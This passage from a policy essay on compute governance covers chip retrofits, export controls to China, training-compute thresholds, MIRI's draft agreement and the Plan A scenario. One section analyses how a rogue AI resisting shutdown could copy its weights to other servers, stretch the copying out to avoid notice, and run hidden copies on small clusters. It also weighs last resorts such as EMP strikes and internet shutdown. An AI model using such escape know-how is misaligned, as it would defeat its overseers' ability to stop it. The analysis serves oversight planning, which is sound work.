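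But 16% would still be a lot of hardware. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so at this growth rate the total is now about 50 million, as much compute as 34 data centres the size of Colossus 2.

The calculation also assumes that every chip sold from now on has the new feature, which is impossible. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If manufacturers started work in December 2026, the older chips would drop out sometime between mid-2030 and late 2034.

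Starting late doesn't change how quickly modified chips grow as a share of the total, but every nine months of delay doubles the number of chips without the feature. If the first modified chips go on sale two years from now, they will still make up 84% of the total after two more years, but the unmodified stock will be about 320 million H100-equivalents, instead of 50 million if sales began now.

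Manufacturers could shorten the wait by retrofitting existing hardware. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a server's network card with one that acts as the guarantee processor. An attacker could separate this add-on from the chip more easily than a built-in feature, so it would need its own enclosure. Only firmware and retrofits work on the 50 million existing chips, so a government that wants control before 2030 probably has to accept their weaker security.

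### Stopping an AI system that is already running

The same controls might stop an AI system that acts against its own operators, for example by attacking other computers or resisting correction. The owner usually wants such a system to stop, so the controls have to work against the software running on the chips rather than against a company hiding chips from inspectors.

An AI system needs working chips, electricity to power and cool them, and somebody to replace parts that fail. People now provide all of these. Cutting the electricity stops the system at once. Withholding repairs takes longer, because most of the hardware keeps running for some time without them. The system could escape this dependence only by controlling machines that can do the physical work, or by persuading or paying people to do it.

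A more immediate problem is that the system's weights can be copied to any site with enough chips. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres, and that a system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any servers it can reach before people act.

Copying a large model takes some time. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits per second carries 1.25 gigabytes per second:

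(2 × 10^12 bytes) ÷ (1.25 × 10^9 bytes per second) = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Over a link of 100 megabytes per second, as in the earlier example of limiting bandwidth between groups of chips, the copying would take 5.6 hours. Slow links could therefore give staff several hours to notice a theft instead of half an hour, though a system could spread the copying over weeks to avoid attention.

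The copies would be hard to find. Epoch AI finds data centres hard to spot when they use less than 100 megawatts. A copy running on 50 H100s would use around 63 kilowatts before cooling and networking, less than a thousandth of that. Investigators would have to rely on network traffic, cloud companies' customer records or reports from people who noticed something odd.

### Last resorts against a rogue AI

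In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, examines what the United States could do if such a system had already spread around the world. He assumes that the system imminently threatens people on a large scale and may be able to survive without human maintainers. He considers three measures with worldwide reach that the United States might take quickly and alone, and excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

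One way to disable an AI's hardware is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Each explosion would create a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The AI might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the pulse tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding.

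The damage to everyone else would be immense. The pulses could wreck power grids and communications that people need to live and to fight the AI. The attack would look like a first strike to other nuclear states, which might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that this may not be a viable option, and that cutting power to the targets would be better where authorities know their location.

Another measure is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. The United States could try to disable the 13 root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are headquartered there. But other computers store copies of the records, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses directly. Authorities could instead make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that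 traffic follows, but many of these companies are abroad.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned undersea cables, and many private links and satellites. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. This would slow the AI's spread but would not remove existing copies. Banks, hospitals and emergency services could lose systems they depend on, and the people hunting for the remaining copies would have to coordinate without the internet.

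The last measure is to fight the AI with other software. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would find and delete its copies. The defenders would have whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI might have to steal its compute. However, a program able to beat an unrestrained AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers this approach more promising than the other two, but highly speculative.

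The study finds none of the three measures reliable and recommends prevention and planning with other countries before a crisis. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that rehearsed such a crisis, with participants playing the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Expiring licences could eventually offer a less destructive option. If all AI chips needed them, authorities could stop every chip within days by no longer issuing licences, while hospitals and power grids kept their ordinary computers. With eight-day licences, a rogue system could run for up to eight days after the decision. Shorter licences would reduce that delay, but if they lasted only an hour, a brief failure of the licensing service would stop AI everywhere. An internet shutdown would also block online renewals, so it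 would stop harmless and dangerous chips alike unless somebody delivered licences another way.

### Whether people can always unplug it

The common reply to worries about rogue AI, that someone can always pull the plug, is largely true of a system confined to one data centre, because the operator can disconnect the site from the power grid, its batteries and its generators. But someone has to notice the problem and have the authority to act before the model's weights are copied elsewhere. An operator who suspects a problem but can't prove it may also hesitate because idle hardware is expensive.

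When the model runs on several clouds, no single off-switch can stop every copy. The developer can tell Amazon, Google and Microsoft to stop the copies it knows about, and all three have good reasons to comply. An agreed procedure and a tested list of contacts would make this much faster. This would not stop copies that the AI or a thief has placed elsewhere, perhaps on hijacked computers of the kind Dario Amodei fears, and nobody can prove that no such copies exist.

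Once a developer has published a model's weights, thousands of people may have them, most of them legitimate users, and no single operator could stop them all. A government could order cloud companies to remove the model, but private owners could keep running it. Simple licences would help only if the authority was willing to stop every chip that might run the model, including those doing unrelated work. The guarantee processors could in principle block one particular model if they recognised altered versions of it, but they too would have no effect on the tens of millions of H100-equivalents sold without them.

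## Export controls as a way for one state to gain time

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. This is by far the largest attempt to control AI through its hardware. Some supporters now say the controls could also gain time for alignment. They argue that a country with a long lead can spend part of it on safety without falling behind.

### From the first limits to the H200

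The 2022 rules set a limit on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

A chip needed a licence if it reached 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections. In October 2023 the government dropped the connection test, so these chips needed a licence too.

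Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but faster memory. That made it poor for training but good for generating answers, which depends mainly on memory speed. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, then allowed it that August in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200 for a 25% share. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, at more than three times the 2022 limit.

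Few of these sales happened. Beijing told Chinese AI companies to hold off buying H200s to protect China's own chip industry, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. Eastland reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China. But the episode shows that basing a long alignment effort on export controls is risky, because one president can trade them away within months.

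### Renting chips abroad

The early rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers containing Nvidia chips. Sending their training data over the internet could have taken months, so each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it.

The US government was drafting limits on AI chip exports to Malaysia and Thailand by July 2025 (Bangkok Post, *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*), but took another 16 months to issue them. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) describes the two main parts of the rule, which took effect in November 2026.

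The first part applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company based in China, or in one of the other countries on an American arms-control list. Using the H100's figure from above:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

750 H100s running at half their peak speed would need about 8.5 years for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The limit therefore lets Chinese companies run inference and small experiments but not train frontier models. They can't easily get around it by splitting a run between sites, because the rule adds together linked data centres that share a workload. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February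 2027 to get a licence.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. American companies operating there are exempt if they file monthly reports. The same rule formally cancelled a January 2025 system that sorted all countries into tiers and had never been enforced.

Export controls depend heavily on whether exporters can find out who a data centre's customers really are. Exporters must record who owns those customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A front company like those in the alleged smuggling cases could still deceive them.

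Congress may soon make the controls harder to reverse. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months and give Congress a larger role in changing the rules. Under the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking machines, American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose controls on those countries' companies directly. Lawmakers have agreed to put both bills into the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over chip rentals, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. That bill was not included, but the AI Overwatch Act has its own provisions on rentals.

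### How long the American lead is

Estimates of the US lead over China in compute differ because they measure different things. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the US share of the world's capacity at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of 5 to 1. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at 9 to 1. The Institute for Progress compared only the leading developers and found a ratio of 16 to 1, even after including the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

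The lead in models is smaller. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. It suggests adding two months because American companies wait longer before releasing their best models.

The Institute for Progress calculates that 16 times as much compute should give a lead of about 13 months. It thinks Chinese developers recover half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says that the Chinese company Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Anthropic's model Claude in three months.

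These figures give a rough exchange rate between compute and time. Going from equal compute to 16 times as much takes four doublings:

13 months ÷ 4 doublings = 3.25 months per doubling

At this rate, American developers who gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead, and those who gave up three quarters would lose six and a half months, nearly all of it. The new rule on renting would help them a little. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites Institute for Progress figures that renting may supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. ChinaTalk's estimate is two fifths. Stopping all such renting would add roughly six to ten weeks to the American lead.

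Ordinary safety rules cause far less delay than this. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules under discussion in late 2025, such as publishing safety policies and testing for dangerous abilities, would add about 1% to the cost of training. Outside audits and chip tracking might add another 1%. At 3.25 months per doubling, a 2% loss of compute causes a delay of about three days.

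The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for alignment is longer than a lead of seven to nine months. If American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers could keep copying existing American models and might catch up within a year.

A slowdown would use up less of the lead than a stop, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. They can distill American models, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and adopt methods that Americans have already shown to work. When American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the Plan A scenario, makes the same argument for slowing American companies even without a treaty.

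The United States could also lengthen its lead by making its models harder to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that without copying, China would be 13 to 14 months behind, which is about the low end of the lead Amodei asks for. Anthropic says that hiding its models' full reasoning has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around this. Theft is a bigger danger, because chip controls can't protect the lead if the models are poorly guarded. Parrack warns that a state that stole an American model's weights could erase the lead overnight, and that the companies are not on course to prevent it.

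Parrack's case for slowing down relies less on the lead in models. He estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, far below the 16 to 1 above. By his estimate, this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American developer could then match its rival's pace with 29% of its own compute (1 ÷ 3.5) and use the rest for safety and security. Even if Chinese models caught up, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. This is a good reply to the fear that losing a few months would be disastrous, unless the first country to reach some level of AI gains a decisive advantage.

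### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

When Amodei proposed slowing down in September 2026, President Trump replied that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei, but Alberto, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded that the slowdown wouldn't happen with both the US and Chinese governments against it.

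A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition between American companies. If Anthropic is only weeks behind OpenAI, OpenAI can't slow down just because Alibaba is seven months behind. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which AI company employees signed, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Export controls relieve some of the pressure on the country, but the companies would still need a domestic rule or an agreement among themselves.

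Supporters of the controls also want both a large lead for democracies and time for caution, but every month spent on caution makes the lead smaller. In May 2026 Anthropic called for tighter controls so that democracies could secure a commanding lead by 2028 and avoid a neck-and-neck race. Amodei wants that lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down, as Kumari (2026) observes in *AI slow down*. Nobody has said how many months of the lead they would be willing to give up, or who would decide.

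So far companies have given up very little time. OpenAI paused training Astra and Anthropic postponed pretraining, which delayed them by a total of about two months between them. Parrack thinks a steadier pace might lose almost no time, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. That is believable for a small slowdown that prevents such accidents, but a small slowdown can't provide an extra year of alignment research.

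### Slower developers, faster chipmaking

There is strong evidence that China is short of AI chips. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours. Huawei could use Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips this year, and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest. Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. About two thirds of China's AI compute will still come from American chips at the end of 2027.

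Enforcement also seems to matter. After the US government threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

The controls explain only part of the shortage. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they couldn't have bought as many chips even in a free market. It is also harder to show that the controls slowed the development of Chinese models. NDTV reports that China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions. The gap might have closed altogether without them, but nobody can observe that.

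Critics fear that the controls will backfire by pushing China to build its own supply chain. President Xi Jinping is spending heavily on making everything from chips to models at home. ASML can't sell its best machines to China, but still expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from selling less advanced ones there. Huawei has offered to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, so its chips may soon compete with Nvidia's abroad.

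Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 chip even when Washington was willing to allow its sale. This suggests that China would now pursue its own chips even without the controls, though four years of restrictions probably helped persuade Beijing that American supply was unreliable. Lifting the controls would immediately give Chinese developers more compute and might do little to slow Chinese chipmaking.

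China's output would have to double relative to America's every year for almost six years to close a gap of 50 to 1. Astral Codex Ten says China's planners expect to need ten years to catch up.

How much export controls weaken compute governance depends on how long alignment takes. If a halt of a year or two in the late 2020s is enough, the United States and its allies will probably still control most of the supply of advanced chips during it. A halt lasting decades would be much harder to enforce, because China could eventually be making large numbers of those chips in plants that the United States cannot regulate.

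### How the controls look from Beijing

In his September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development, and also for Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony", according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out that Amodei wants China's help with the slowdown while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. A foreign ministry spokesman said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the governance of AI, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026).

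Xiang has a point, because a Chinese official who reads the essay can reasonably conclude that China is supposed to slow down and stay behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place. It therefore proposes threatening to restrict trade to get a deal that binds both countries.

China can make such threats too. It supplies rare earths for missiles and drones, as well as many components of American data centres, and it agreed to keep rare earths flowing as part of a trade truce in 2025. When the November rule came out, Beijing called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Trump and Xi still discussed AI in Shenzhen that week, so the controls haven't made talks impossible. The controls can even help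 talks if China expects something in return for agreeing. But they give China no reason to slow down if Washington means to keep them whatever China does.

China is also preparing export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would cover running a restricted model on servers abroad, but it would not cover foreigners' use of the model through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

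China has much less hardware to withhold than the United States, so its export controls aim mainly at know-how and models. They could still matter for alignment, because most Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models. A licensing system could let Beijing block a dangerous release, and the commerce ministry lists preventing misuse as one aim of the controls.

### Countries with little or no AI compute

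Most governments have no chips to withhold and depend on decisions made elsewhere. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped this dependence in October 2023 by listing every site, or "cloud region", where six large American and Chinese cloud companies rented out computers. They recorded which Nvidia chips each region offered (the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 or the new H100).

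| | Cloud regions | With any of these chips | With A100s | With H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| European Union | 34 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| All others | 90 | 41 | 13 | 0 |

The researchers use "Compute North" for countries with chips suited to training and "Compute South" for those with chips better suited to inference. Thirteen countries and territories, among them Brazil, Malaysia and South Africa, had only V100s. Most of the world was a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips in any public cloud. South Africa was the only African country with public cloud AI chips.

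The census counted regions, not chips, and left out Google's TPUs and companies' private data centres. Ten experts interviewed by the researchers generally thought that American regions also had more chips each, so the real inequality was probably greater. Export controls explain China's lack of H100s but not Brazil's. Nvidia's closer ties to American customers and earlier demand in the United States are more likely reasons.

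A country without data centres can't inspect them or refuse to host a training run, so compute governance gives it almost no say. But hosting them may not be enough. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a later paper by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates three questions: how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. A country can have plenty of compute on its territory and still depend on foreign companies to own the data centres and supply the chips.

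Malaysia, for example, has approved data-centre investments worth about $95 billion since 2021, according to NextShark's *U.S. limits AI chip sales to four Southeast Asian countries*. Shares in two Malaysian data-centre builders fell by nearly 20% the day after Washington announced the November rule. American companies can still bring in chips without a licence, so the rule favours American ownership of the data centres that Malaysia attracts.

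*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) explains that many regions want to rely less on outsiders for compute because export controls have shown that outsiders can cut it off. Built-in licences would make this dependence much more direct. A hospital system or an army using chips that need a new American licence every eight days could lose the use of them within eight days. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, distinguishes a government's claim to jurisdiction over a data centre from real control, which also requires enforcement power and the company's cooperation. An off-switch in the chip would require neither, so buyers have more reason to fear it than a legal claim.

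### Exchanging chips for safety rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would reward countries for accepting control. An international agency would set safety standards for frontier AI and check whether each country's regulation met them. Only countries that passed could import large numbers of advanced chips, but the others could apply again after improving their rules.

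The proposal is modeled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which forbids its members to export nuclear material to countries that don't accept international safeguards. Unlike uranium, chips go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. Only the states that dominate the supply chain, which are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, would need to cooperate at first.

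The agreement's members would first give each chip an identity number and register every sale. Next they would make each seller responsible for knowing where its chips went, and later they would require security features in the chips. They would wait until after these steps to make access to chips conditional on the safety standards.

Belfield's plan would use the same power over chips as the present controls, but for a purpose closer to alignment. Washington now refuses to let Chinese companies have its best chips, however carefully they train their models. The plan would instead give access to countries that regulate AI carefully. It would also answer part of the complaint from countries like Malaysia, because they could find out in advance what they had to do.

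Belfield himself raises several objections to the plan. Like the current controls, it would give countries a reason to smuggle chips or make their own. In 2024 he thought smuggling was fairly insignificant, but that looks doubtful given Epoch AI's later estimate. The plan would also allow only some countries to have a dangerous technology, which is a long-standing grievance about the nuclear treaty. Gulf states that buy many chips but regulate AI lightly might resent this most.

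China is the hardest case. Belfield expects the agency would probably start without it, because of its rivalry with the United States and fears of Chinese espionage. If China did want to join, Washington would have to let a rival buy its best chips, giving up part of the lead that the controls are meant to protect. After the H200 affair, it also isn't clear that Beijing would accept the chips, though Chinese companies want them enough to smuggle and rent them. The offer would be more attractive to countries with no chip industry to protect, as long as Huawei can't supply them with chips that are nearly as good.

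## Limits on training compute in law and between rival states

Belfield would let an international agency judge whether a country's AI rules are good enough. Other proposals set a numerical threshold, usually for the total FLOP of a training run. A rule can impose duties on developers whose runs exceed the threshold, or it can forbid those runs.

### Thresholds that trigger duties

Two laws already use training compute to decide which AI developers must meet extra requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must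 publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety plan and follow it.

Neither law stops anyone from training a larger model. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but by then the model exists. The threshold picks out the few developers worth a regulator's attention before anyone knows what their models can do. If the threshold is slightly wrong, a harmless model gets some unnecessary testing or a regulator misses one it should have seen. The same error in a ban would either block useful work or permit a dangerous training run, so people argue much more about where to set the limit for a ban.

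Several proposals before Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major ones, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to limiting progress, because it would let the government restrict how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, less than six months before the date by which Jack Clark expects AI to be able to build its own successor.

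No government has yet accepted a ceiling on its own developers' compute. The closest existing rule, the American limit on how many chips Chinese companies can rent abroad, restrains a rival.

### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI drafted such a ceiling in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. It has these thresholds:

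| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Forbidden |

These limits are low. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 (2023) at 2 × 10^25, so GPT-2 would need no permission and GPT-4 would be at 20 times the limit. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using those models. Many of their weights are public and nobody can recall them, but governments might still stop people from improving them substantially, which is why there is a separate limit on further training.

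MIRI would prefer to limit what a model can do, but it proposes limiting training compute, measured in FLOP, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

To keep large runs from happening out of sight, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared and monitored site. The figure of 16 follows from the thresholds. At half their peak speed:

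16 chips × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

10^22 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 15 days

10^24 FLOP ÷ (8 × 10^15 FLOP per second) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

A hobbyist is unlikely to run 16 such chips flat out for two weeks by accident, and a cheat would have to stay hidden for four years. (MIRI gives about one week for the smaller run, which fits 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 does that twice as fast, so the forbidden run would then take two years.)

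The chip rule gives weaker protection against further training of old models. Sixteen H100s could do 10^23 FLOP of this training in about five months. Their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes is too small for a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, but many smaller published models would fit.

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, bring them into declared sites and submit a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require two weeks' notice and approval. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. The large data centres would not need to move, and intelligence agencies probably know about them already. But 120 days looks unrealistic for the smaller clusters, since there is no central list of older chips. MIRI suggests that the American government could take them by eminent domain, its power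 to seize private property for public use if it pays compensation.

For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only methods on an approved list. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. An American hospital that wanted to train a mid-sized model might therefore need a Chinese official's signature, unless it qualified for one of the draft's exemptions, which cover areas such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

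Occasional visits would not be enough at a large site. Colossus 2, using all its chips at half their peak speed, could pass the forbidden threshold in under half an hour:

10^24 FLOP ÷ (7.4 × 10^20 FLOP per second) ≈ 1,350 seconds, or about 23 minutes

Inspectors would need to continuously monitor what the chips were doing, and the methods for that are mostly unfinished. MIRI accepts that a site must therefore shut down if inspectors can't verify its chips.

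The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let people train dangerous models below the threshold. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest, but leave narrow applications such as medical diagnosis unrestricted. MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. MIRI says such restrictions are normally a bad idea, and they would put many scientists under state supervision.

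Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, a country accused of a violation has five days to answer. If the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, confirms the violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that is developing superintelligence, including one in a country that never signed. They must limit the harm to others, explain their actions publicly and stop once the dangerous activity stops. A member must give 12 months' notice before leaving, and during that year the others may make sure it doesn't keep the means to build superintelligence.

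At first, the Executive Council would consist only of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so it could hardly condemn either of them. If one cheated, the other would have to respond on its own. The formal penalties would therefore constrain countries such as Brazil or Japan more than the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

### Whether the limits are too strict

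No model has caused a catastrophe so far, and the largest training runs have used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times MIRI's limit. Sixteen H100s, which MIRI compares to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, would need almost 2,000 years to match one of those runs. If the rule allowed 64 chips, they would still need about 500 years, and fewer universities would have to put their computers under international monitoring.

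The reply is that a cheat only has to reach 10^24 FLOP to break the agreement, and 64 chips could do that in one year instead of four. That moves the dispute to the 10^24 limit. MIRI defends it with an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If this continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would be as good as one of today's largest after less than six years:

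3^5.66 ≈ 500

A halt that may last decades must therefore limit training compute to below today's frontier. The research restrictions are meant to slow this improvement, so the low limit is partly a safeguard in case they fail.

A longer halt requires a stricter limit. Over two years, methods would improve ninefold at the same rate, so a limit of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be enough to keep new models from overtaking today's best. That is 50 times as high as MIRI's limit of 10^24. Someone who agrees with Dario Amodei that alignment needs an extra year or two has little reason to accept the lower limit.

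### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposed a very different agreement in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the agreement as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. After a short halt, companies resume training larger models, but only at monitored sites and below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together.

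The two governments first take joint control of where new chips go. They then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres, which each side's auditors can inspect. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, gives the team's estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips. The equipment to monitor them would take a year or two to develop. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

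The missing 1.5% is not trivial. If China holds a tenth of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents sold so far and hides 1.5% of its share:

50,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.015 = 75,000 H100-equivalents

These could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month at half their peak speed. Such a run would mean that MIRI's agreement had failed. Plan A can tolerate it because the legal projects would have far more compute and better models. Its concern is instead that a hidden project could reach self-improving AI, which Plan A estimates would take more than a decade.

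That estimate is easier to judge with a rule of thumb from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*: ten times as much compute makes runaway self-improvement about five times as fast. A project with 1.5% of the chips has 67 times less compute than one with all of them, so by this rule it would need about 19 years (5^1.82) to do what the larger project does in one. The rule is a guess, though, and a hidden project could borrow ideas from the legal ones.

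Plan A would make that borrowing easy. *AI 2040 transparency plan* divides data centres into two kinds. Inference centres run approved models for customers, who keep most of their privacy. Research centres do the training and experiments, and nearly everything about that work becomes public, including code and training methods, but the weights stay secret. To protect the weights, the plan limits a research centre's outgoing traffic to about one megabyte per second, so stealing a two-terabyte model would take 23 days, and a public database keeps a copy of everything that leaves. Anyone could buy computing time in a research centre and run experiments on the latest models.

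Openness would let outside scientists check a company's safety claims. It would also weaken the reason to race, since a company gains little from an algorithm that its rivals can read about immediately. But the authors guess that with openness about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to hidden projects, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and published only censored reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with the outside. The authors choose openness because they fear bad regulation more than hidden projects.

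*Total research transparency would be nice*, by a member of METR's staff, points out that for total transparency, governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up enormously valuable secrets, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The staff member expects a more limited system in which outside auditors, but not the public, see the research.

The timetable begins in 2029, when large-scale AI research stops for about six months. Training speeds up again in the early 2030s under the rising ceiling. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems watch them. The authors think these safeguards can work for AI at this level, though not for superintelligence. Around 2040, if everyone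 is confident that the systems are aligned, governments hand them some powers, and superintelligence follows. If alignment is still unsolved, the pause can continue.

A critical essay, also called *AI 2040*, objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all the compute but has no procedure for deciding what to allow. American officials might think a new model safe to train while Chinese officials do not. MIRI's draft does have a default for such cases, because a run can't start unless both sides approve it.

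### Longer halts and smaller supplies of chips

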